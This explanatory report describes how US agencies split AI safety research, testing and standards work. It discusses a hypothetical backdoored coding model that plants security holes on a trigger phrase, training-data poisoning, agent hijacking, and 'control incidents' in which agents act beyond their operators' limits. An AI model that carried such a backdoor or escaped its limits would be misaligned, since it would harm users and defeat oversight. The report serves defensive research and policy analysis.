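# The division of AI safety research between US mission agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

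## Which agencies are involved, and what does each do?

Several US federal bodies share the work of AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems do what people intend, withstand attack, stay under human control and refuse to help with serious harm. Some are mission agencies, which fund research to serve a task of their own. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) does this for the military, its counterpart IARPA for the intelligence services, and the Department of Energy for energy and nuclear weapons. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university science in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute, builds tests and writes guidance but does not regulate AI. A small centre within NIST examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The centre has had three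 names since 2023, and this report calls it CAISI, after the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### One method, five kinds of work

Between a laboratory idea and a safer system in a government office lie five kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Question it answers | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Can anyone find a method that works? | DARPA, IARPA, university teams with NSF grants, the Energy Department's laboratories |
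| Measurement | How well does the method work on cases its inventors have never seen? | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory |
| Model testing | What will this particular commercial model do? | CAISI, with help from the security agencies |
| Standards | What should developers and testers do, and how should they report it? | NIST and private standards bodies |
| Purchasing | What must a seller show before the government pays? | The General Services Administration (GSA) and the Pentagon |

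A hypothetical case shows how they connect. Suppose a company sells a language model that writes sound code until a request contains a certain harmless-looking phrase, and then adds a security hole. Ordinary testing will miss the fault because no tester has a reason to type the phrase. A university group thinks it can find such faults by examining the model's internal activity rather than its answers.

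The group's most likely sponsor is DARPA, through AI Forge, its joint programme with NSF on interpretability (explaining what goes on inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The group uses the money to build a detector and reports that it works. That report deserves some caution because the group chose the models it practised on.

Someone other than the detector's developers has to score it. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory could assemble a fresh set of models, plant faults in half of them, keep the answer key and run the detector. It would count false alarms as well as faults found, because a detector that flags every model would catch every fault. Test material that developers never see is called sequestered data. NIST already uses this idea in its AI Technology Evaluation, unveiled in July 2026, which supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley,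 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Companies also build such tests. Scale AI, a data company, worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions covering both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company held the data back because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

A good score does not yet show that the detector works on the commercial model. To test it on that model, CAISI needs the developer's cooperation, and it has agreements for this purpose. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In a presentation of 27 March, NIST (2026) listed what CAISI gets from its memoranda of understanding: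 privileged access to models, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers may attack a model's safeguards. NIST did not specify whether privileged access includes a model's internals, which this detector would need.

If the detector is shown to work, NIST can write it into guidance. CAISI's draft on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, gives evaluators methods for making results valid, transparent and reproducible, and a later edition could include a check for hidden faults. NIST also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to private standards bodies to develop. Following the guidance or standards is voluntary unless a buyer requires it. GSA could do so by contract, obliging every seller of a coding model to run the check and share the result.

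Methods rarely move smoothly from research to testing. DARPA can fund a detector that nobody evaluates, and a developer can decline to give CAISI access to an unreleased model.

### The funders, the testers and the buyers

DARPA funds military research through programmes that end on a date set at the outset. Its programme managers pick a hard technical goal, pay outside teams to pursue it and then move on. The agency has no laboratories of its own to continue the work. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the text of which is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House recommended a DARPA-led programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, with CAISI and NSF as collaborators. It reasoned that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at stake.

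IARPA works in much the same way for the intelligence agencies, which worry that an analyst will rely on a language model that reasons badly or reveals secrets. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, NIST runs an AI Consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, and one of the consortium's task groups works with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerabilities.

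NSF exists to advance science and has no operational task that its research must support. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the foundation as a major federal funder of AI research that works by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators across the country. Researchers therefore have a large say in which safety questions NSF funds.

The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and staff with direct experience of nuclear, chemical and biological hazards. Its most prominent AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy is to combine the laboratories' computers and data into one research system. The mission's purpose is to speed up science rather than make AI safer. The same is true of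 the agreement that NIST and the department's Office of Science signed under the mission in August 2026. NIST's announcement listed its fields as biotechnology, quantum science and materials.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its centre for AI security published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency. The practices address what the three call a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. They include strict allowlists for network access and a shutdown policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

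At the Pentagon, test and evaluation means deciding whether a system works well enough to buy and field. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major systems, and the armed services also have their own test organisations. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) spreads the use of AI through the department and has written guidance on testing it. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and its programmes and partnerships continue as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

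GSA buys goods and services for other agencies and does not fund research. In March 2026, NIST listed it among the bodies that have a memorandum of understanding with CAISI, so the people who measure models have at least a formal connection to those who write contracts.

### CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory

NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology, in the wording that Schlenoff of NIST used in a keynote for the American National Standards Institute. Two parts of the institute study AI safety for the outside world, and they are easy to confuse. (Another branch manages NIST's own use of AI tools.)

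The Information Technology Laboratory is the older and more general of them. In the March 2026 presentation, NIST said the laboratory aims to transform how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems. The laboratory's GenAI evaluations cover text, images, video, code and deepfakes. Another project, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organisations work out what good or harm a system does once people use it.

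CAISI's aims are more about trade and security. It works to spread American AI through the economy, follow the competition with China, and protect American models from adversaries. It tests specific frontier models, both domestic and foreign. Some of its tests measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, while others measure skills that could help an attacker in cyber operations, chemistry or biology. To measure how easily an outsider can hijack an AI agent, CAISI built a replica of an office software suite with thousands of realistic files.

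In the hidden-fault example, the laboratory could report that the detector catches eight out of ten faults, while CAISI could report that one company's model has such a fault.

In practice, the boundary is less clear, because both units do measurement research and write guidance. CAISI wrote the draft on automated evaluations, while NIST's cybersecurity specialists, who belong to the laboratory, are adapting the institute's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will work with other NIST staff on guidelines and voluntary standards. The page reserves for CAISI the role of industry's main point of contact in government, the voluntary agreements with developers, and the lead in unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. This leaves classified work to agencies such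 as NSA and the Energy Department.

CAISI is small compared with the other agencies involved. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center had no permanent director then, and the head of NIST was filling in.

### Who coordinates them

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is formally responsible for coordination. It advises the president and brings agencies together but does not control their budgets. Its AI mandate comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of a larger law dated 1 January 2021, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The act provided for a coordinating office within the Office of Science and Technology Policy and a committee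 of the agencies concerned. Schlenoff also listed NIST as a co-chair of the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body through which science agencies confer.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 comes closest to a written allocation of tasks. It recommends over 90 actions, of which more than 25 name NIST, by the agency's own count. Besides the DARPA programme, the White House recommended that NIST, the Energy Department and NSF lead the science of evaluating models, that the Energy Department and NSF invest in secure testbeds, and that CAISI convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. It also recommended that NIST publish resources for agencies that want to run their own evaluations. The White House proposed that the government contract only with developers of language models "free from top-down ideological bias". This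 condition shows that the administration is willing to use contracts to shape models, though it has little to do with hidden faults. The plan provides no money for these actions and sets few deadlines.

CAISI founded and chairs a narrower body for national security testing, the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). In March 2026 its other members were the Homeland Security, Energy and Defense departments, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's list of members did not include NSF or IARPA, two of the main research funders.

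Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. On 4 October 2026 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. Two former officials also told AP anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others expect the arrangement to bring it attention and perhaps money. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions about the centre, so the report of this arrangement rests on those two accounts.

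### Three names and an executive order

The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats that change as a turn away from "safety". By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

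The last of these names reflects Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It instructs agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as whatever the existing statute covers as artificial intelligence, including spam filters and chess programs. Researchers, by contrast, normally use "superintelligence" only for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

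The order does not change the wording of existing regulations, contracts or grants. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, its near-term effects are expected to be administrative. The commentary's one reservation is that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, and many contract and grant terms depend on the current one. Until Congress acts, the order changes no agency's task. It does make the record harder to search, because the incident practices of October 2026 refer to the AI Action Plan as the "SI Action Plan".

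### Overlap, gap and turf conflict

Two agencies overlap when they do the same kind of work on the same question. A gap is a question that needs work but that no agency is both assigned and funded to study. In a turf conflict, two bodies claim authority over the same decision, or one protects its role at the expense of the result.

Overlap between agencies is often useful. If NIST finds that the detector catches nine faults in ten, and an Energy Department laboratory that plants its own faults finds that it catches only five in ten, the detector has probably learned the quirks of NIST's test models. A single tester would have missed this. Replication helps only when the testers build their material separately and then compare results, because two agencies that use the same test set will repeat the same mistake. Work would later go undone if the DARPA programme ended and nobody was responsible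 for adapting the detector to next year's models.

Agencies' roles in incident reporting overlap, which can lead to conflict. Under the October 2026 practices, a company whose agent escapes its limits should voluntarily report the details to both CAISI and NSA's centre, in addition to any report the law requires it to make to CISA. In the same week, the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. One incident could therefore be reported to four places. This is harmless if the agencies share what they receive, but it becomes a turf conflict if two of them claim the right to decide what the company must do next.

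## What can NIST and CAISI do without regulatory power?

NIST and CAISI can test a model, tell its developer what they found and publish guidance for everyone else. They cannot order a developer to hand over a model, repair it or delay its release. If CAISI confirmed the hidden fault in the coding model described above, the company could still put the model on sale without repairing it.

### What the statutes allow

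Three laws define NIST's role in AI. The oldest is the NIST Act. Its section of the U.S. Code titled *Establishment, functions, and activities* sets up the institute as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". The act lets the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, take "all actions necessary and appropriate", but only to accomplish the act's purposes. The first function listed in NIST's extract of its authorities is to help industry develop technology and procedures that improve quality, make products reliable and bring them to market faster. This function lets NIST do a great deal for companies, but gives it no power over a company that does not want its help.

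The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 sets out what NIST must do on AI and what it may do. NIST must advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems, and take part in standards bodies. It also had to work with others, including NSF and the Energy Department, on a framework for managing AI risks. Congress made that framework voluntary and barred NIST from using it to require particular technology products.

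The list of optional activities is longer. NIST's director may support benchmarks, audit methods and measurement research on the safety of AI systems, including their control and resistance to attack. The director may also produce datasets, award grants and sign cooperative research agreements. Congress requires NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI but lets the director decide how much of the underlying safety research to fund.

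The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 extended both lists. It allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. A separate U.S. Code provision, *Artificial intelligence*, requires NIST to keep supporting AI development, including by expanding its scientific staff and research infrastructure and supporting standards for safe and trustworthy systems.

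None of these AI provisions lets NIST demand a model, fine a developer or block a release. They also do not establish CAISI, which the Commerce Department created. NIST says Secretary Howard Lutnick "re-established" the centre under its second name. A later secretary could change its tasks again without a vote in Congress.

State law, like a buyer's contract, can make NIST's guidance binding. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that state legislatures increasingly point developers towards voluntary frameworks such as NIST's. The state then imposes the obligation, and NIST supplies the technical content.

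### How CAISI gets access to models

How much cooperation CAISI needs depends on how a developer distributes its model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough hardware can run it, so CAISI can test it without asking. Other models are available only through the developer's own service. CAISI can use them as a customer would, but the terms of service may forbid attacks on the safeguards, which is why its memoranda include a waiver. CAISI cannot test an unreleased model until the developer agrees to share it.

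The first such agreements date from 29 August 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. A company that stopped sharing its models would embarrass itself, but the government could not sue it for breach of contract.

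CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the agreements are informal, they are easy to sign and also easy to rewrite when the administration changes.

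By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST also said that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let evaluators measure abilities that refusals would hide. A model that refuses to plan a network intrusion may still be able to plan one, and an attacker who steals the model or gets around its refusals can use that ability. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS taskforce.

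When CAISI wants to build something with an outside partner, it uses a different instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data across organisational boundaries. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that they are looking for ways to run an evaluation while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. Developers do not want to hand over their models, and a tester who sends secret questions to a developer's computers risks revealing them. If the research succeeds, CAISI and developers would not need to trust each other as much.

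### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI can evaluate an open-weight model without any agreement with its developer, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on rented cloud processors in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months.

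The evaluation used nine tests in five fields. Developers had no access to PortBench, CAISI's test of whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, is also unpublished, although a few outside parties may have seen it. For the cyber test, CAISI selected 285 difficult security challenges from a platform developed by Arizona State University. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by V4 Pro and two of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

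| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
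| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

To turn such results into one number, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

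p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro was closest in ability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

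Nearly all of the gap comes from the tests in the first three rows of the table, for which DeepSeek had not reported results. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on these tests, and by at most seven on the other six. One possible explanation is that V4 Pro's training fitted it to well-known public tests. Another is that several of those tests have become too easy to separate good models, since all three models score above 90% in mathematics. It is unclear from the results which explanation is right, and both may be.

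There are good reasons to take the evaluation seriously even though CAISI has a mandate to follow the competition with China. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not choose them afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. In an earlier round, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had ranked the company's models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

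The eight-month figure is still less reliable than it looks. It depends on weighting five fields equally, and a buyer who cares only about mathematics would see almost no lag. CAISI also capped how much text the models could process on the software and cyber tasks, and NIST acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably in part because of that cap. CAISI withholds PortBench to keep it out of training data, so outsiders cannot rerun it. The evaluation also covers only ability and cost, not how readily V4 Pro helps with harmful requests, which CAISI's other recent product addresses for chemistry.

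### DualChem

DualChem is the first test from CAISI's research agreement with Scale AI, which the two announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop. The test's 600 questions cover molecular design, synthesis and the handling of chemical information. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem focuses on realistic questions whose purpose is unclear, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could yield either a useful material or a dangerous one.

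Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

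These are Scale's own results, and the company sells testing services to governments and businesses. Its head of policy told FedScoop that it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about. DualChem also doesn't directly measure what officials most want to know, which is uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person could already do. A model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly may give a novice a lot of uplift or very little, depending on whether the novice can spot the wrong answers and do the laboratory work. Measuring uplift directly requires people to attempt a task with and without the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on which CAISI invited comments on 24 November 2026, addresses how to evaluate uplift.

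### Is the lack of power an advantage?

Companies can give CAISI help that a regulator would find hard to compel. A regulator can demand a model, but a good evaluation also needs engineers who will explain how the model works, remove its safeguards and admit where they think it is weak. A company that expects a fine or a ban has a strong reason to let its lawyers answer instead. It has less to fear from a measurement institute that cannot punish it, and it may learn something useful from the tests. CAISI also gives practical help to organisations that use AI. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), its head of applied systems, Stevie Bergman, described running pilots and evaluations with experts in particular sectors and turning the lessons into guidelines.

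The record partly supports this view. Five leading developers have signed agreements with the centre, and they often give it models with the safeguards reduced or removed. AP reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That request is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer may prefer a well-funded adviser to a regulator.

However, a tester that depends on goodwill has only the access that developers choose to give. A company is most likely to withhold a model when it is rushing to release it or suspects the results will be bad, which is when an outside test matters most. The count of 40 evaluations does not show how often this happens, because NIST gave no figure for models released without a CAISI test. It also did not report how many faults developers fixed because of one.

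Developers can also ignore what CAISI finds. AP compares the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. CAISI cannot prescribe anything, so it can influence an unwilling developer only through publicity and by informing agencies that do have power. It gave up much of its influence through publicity when it stopped publishing its assessments of particular models. Congress was asking about the halt by August 2026. CAISI still publishes general guidance, as the November draft shows, but buyers cannot use it to find out which model failed.

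The two sides are partly arguing about different powers, one to require testing and the other to block releases. Congress could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing and leave any decision about release to another body. CAISI would then have guaranteed access but still couldn't punish anyone. Developers might become less forthcoming if a regulator could see the results, and the United States has no experience with compulsory testing of frontier models to show how much. But that risk is a much stronger argument against letting CAISI block releases than against guaranteeing it models to test.

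### Money, staff and the bill in Congress

Legal power would be of limited use to a centre without the staff to exercise it. Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The amount matches AP's figure, but "up to" makes it a ceiling rather than a guaranteed sum.

Larger figures usually refer to something other than CAISI's budget. The U.S. Code, for example, authorises $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025. Those amounts cover everything NIST does under its AI section, and CAISI's testing is only part of that. They are also authorisations, which set out what Congress may later provide, and an agency can't spend the money until Congress appropriates it.

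The centre has also lost staff, AP reports, and has repeatedly changed directors. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the centre into law, so that abolishing it would take an act of Congress. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The House Science, Space and Technology Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

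Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed one amendment to provide $100 million a year and another to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. Even $100 million would be only slightly more than the British centre's budget of roughly $80 million.

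Roll Call's account of the bill includes no power for the centre to require a developer to provide a model. The committee also relied on voluntary measures in other bills it approved that day, which would have NIST set up a programme to track AI flaws and develop resources for documenting models. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's legal status with safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Overriding those laws could reduce NIST's influence somewhat if they include ones that refer developers to its framework.

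## What does DARPA fund, and how does AI Forge divide the work?

CAISI's budget goes to testing models, with little left for inventing better tests. DARPA funds inventions, usually through fixed-term programmes. AI Forge departs from much of this format, and some of its research questions are close to CAISI's work.

### How a DARPA programme works

A DARPA programme starts with a manager who believes that a hard problem has become solvable. Managers join the agency for only a few years, often from a university or a company, so they have little time for a project that isn't making progress. Programmes typically last three to five years, according to Granted AI, which sells grant services, and a public announcement sets the technical objectives in advance. DARPA usually pays several teams to try different approaches to the same goal, and it can drop the weaker teams between phases.

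Intrinsic Market Resilience, for which DARPA invited proposals in September 2026, is a good example of the form, although it concerns markets rather than AI. Teams will build tools that find weaknesses in a market's rules, such as a way to create an artificial shortage, and suggest repairs. According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs*, DARPA's confidence comes from a small earlier study. Researchers modelled about a tenth of Nasdaq's order processing and conjectured that the order book held only executable orders. Automated reasoning software found counterexamples, and the researchers then ruled out one unusual kind of order and proved the conjecture for the repaired model.

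The full programme will run for 32 months in three phases. In the first phase, teams must prove or find a counterexample to 70% of the conjectures they examine. The target rises to 80% in the second phase and 95% in the third. Teams start with a market they choose themselves, then work on markets that DARPA selects, and finally on markets that likely users of the tools help to choose. Testing on the later markets exposes tools that work only on examples their builders picked. A separate team evaluates the results, and DARPA bars the tool builders from that job.

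### Which safety questions fit

The hidden-fault detector would suit such a programme. A manager could require it to catch 70% of the faults planted in models prepared by outsiders in the first phase and 95% in the last, with a limit on false alarms. Attack and defence are generally easy to score, and DARPA has funded both, through its GARD programme on deceptive inputs and its SABER programme on the security of battlefield AI.

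Reliability can also fit if the manager defines it narrowly. In February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Machine learning provides speed and flexibility, while automated reasoning provides logical proofs that people can check. DARPA complains that developers currently attach reasoning tools to a language model afterwards, which gives weak assurance.

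DARPA's program format works badly when nobody agrees on what would count as an answer. For example, researchers have no accepted measure of whether a model pursues what its developers intend or only appears to during tests. A program manager would have to set a target for a substitute measure, and teams would then work to improve that instead. The format is also a poor fit for work that never finishes, such as testing each new model, replacing benchmark questions that have leaked into training data, and maintaining software after its authors have moved on. DARPA needs a security reason to fund research, which would be hard to find for a study of how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

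The Pentagon supports slower theoretical work outside AI Forge, which gives its teams one year. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million award to a Rutgers-led team that is looking for a mathematical basis for systems that both learn from data and follow explicit rules.

### From the Action Plan to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began as one sentence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan only recommends actions, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* pointed out at the time. DARPA didn't have to act on that sentence, but in January 2026 it held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

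Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, also lists NSF and NIST as participants in the slides of an August talk. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) lists no universities among the participants, though universities will lead all the projects. Companies and security agencies therefore had the largest visible part in choosing the questions.

DARPA's *AI Forge*, published in June 2026, lists fifteen research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. DARPA argues that private companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. The argument is stronger for challenges such as building a model that keeps learning while an enemy feeds it false data, which few commercial customers need. It is weaker for finding out why an AI agent went wrong after a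 hundred steps, which any company that sells agents would like to know.

The programme also has a commercial purpose. NSF's working hypothesis for it is that research done before companies start competing can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. Safety is therefore partly a means to wider use, and a project showing that agencies should not use some kind of system would partly conflict with that aim.

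### What the challenges ask for

The first interpretability challenge is to identify what causes a model's answers. Many existing methods show only that some feature of the model was associated with an answer. In the hidden-fault example, an existing method might find an internal signal that is active whenever the coding model adds a security hole. A causal method would suppress the signal and check whether the hole disappears. DARPA wants causal methods so that operators can predict what a model will do under stress.

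Other interpretability challenges deal with agents, which plan, use tools and update their memory over many steps. One is to find the cause of a late failure without seeing inside the model. Another is to produce explanations automatically, because experts cannot study every model by hand. DARPA warns that automation could yield "fluent but unfaithful narratives", explanations that read well but do not match what the model did.

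The control challenges look for ways to keep AI systems within the limits that their operators set, and for evidence that they stay there.

The first robustness challenge concerns hidden faults, which an attacker can plant by adding a very small number of manipulated files to a model's training data. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, so it asks for tests that detect a fault's effects even when nobody can find the files. Other challenges cover AI-driven attackers that probe a system thousands of times a second, and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over one member.

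If a system keeps learning in the field, an enemy can slowly corrupt it through the data it learns from. Before the research begins, the DARPA document nevertheless "takes the position" that the operational benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and DARPA asks researchers to solve the security problems. The challenge does not cover whether the military should use these systems at all, which is also a safety question.

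DARPA plans to update the challenges every six months. Regular updates make sense because new models appear every few weeks. But a project takes twelve months, so the list may change twice before a team finishes.

### How the forum works

On 1 June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities what they could contribute. Each institution could submit one response, authorised by a senior official, within three weeks. The request also asked whether the university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection, and what usually delayed such contracts.

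DARPA says the nearly 130 responses validate an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weak evidence of that, because each response was at most eight pages long and did not commit the university to anything.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the forum that connects universities, companies and agencies. A software company, GovSignals, runs its website and handles submissions. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the process:

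1. Riverside Research sends the call for proposals to the forum's members.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council chooses which teams will present at a "Pitch Day", and then selects the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner.
5. The team works for twelve months and demonstrates its results to the council.

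DARPA leads the council, with NSF as co-lead. Marge's diagram also shows two advisory boards, one of frontier companies and one of national security bodies. The forum gives researchers computing power, realistic military data and credits for frontier models. In return, companies can expect early software and a pool of potential recruits.

The exchange gives university teams resources they could rarely afford. One weakness is that a team may find a serious flaw in a model whose developer advises the forum. The forum's published answers to applicants cover visas, licences and page limits in detail, but not whom the team should tell first about such a flaw.

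Credits may also be of limited use for interpretability. The first round offers cloud access but does not let teams host the models. Credits normally buy a model's answers, while the hidden-fault team needs to observe the model's internal activity. Unless a company grants more access, the team will have to develop its detector on open-weight models and hope that it works on closed ones.

The rules exclude the Energy Department's laboratories, other federally funded research centres and non-academic federal agencies, even as partners. Team leaders and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents, though other foreign researchers may take part with approval. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so NIST, a company or another university could use a successful detector without negotiating for permission.

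AI Forge thus differs from the usual DARPA programme in several ways, as a comparison with the market programme shows.

| | Intrinsic Market Resilience | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 32 months in three phases | 12 months per project |
| Goal | One, with numerical targets | Fifteen challenges, updated every six months |
| Check on results | Separate evaluation team | Demonstration to the Governing Council |

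AI Forge can change direction much faster, but its check on results is weaker because a demonstration shows that a tool works on cases its builders chose. Marge's diagram includes "scalable" infrastructure for test and evaluation, but it does not identify an independent body that will score the projects.

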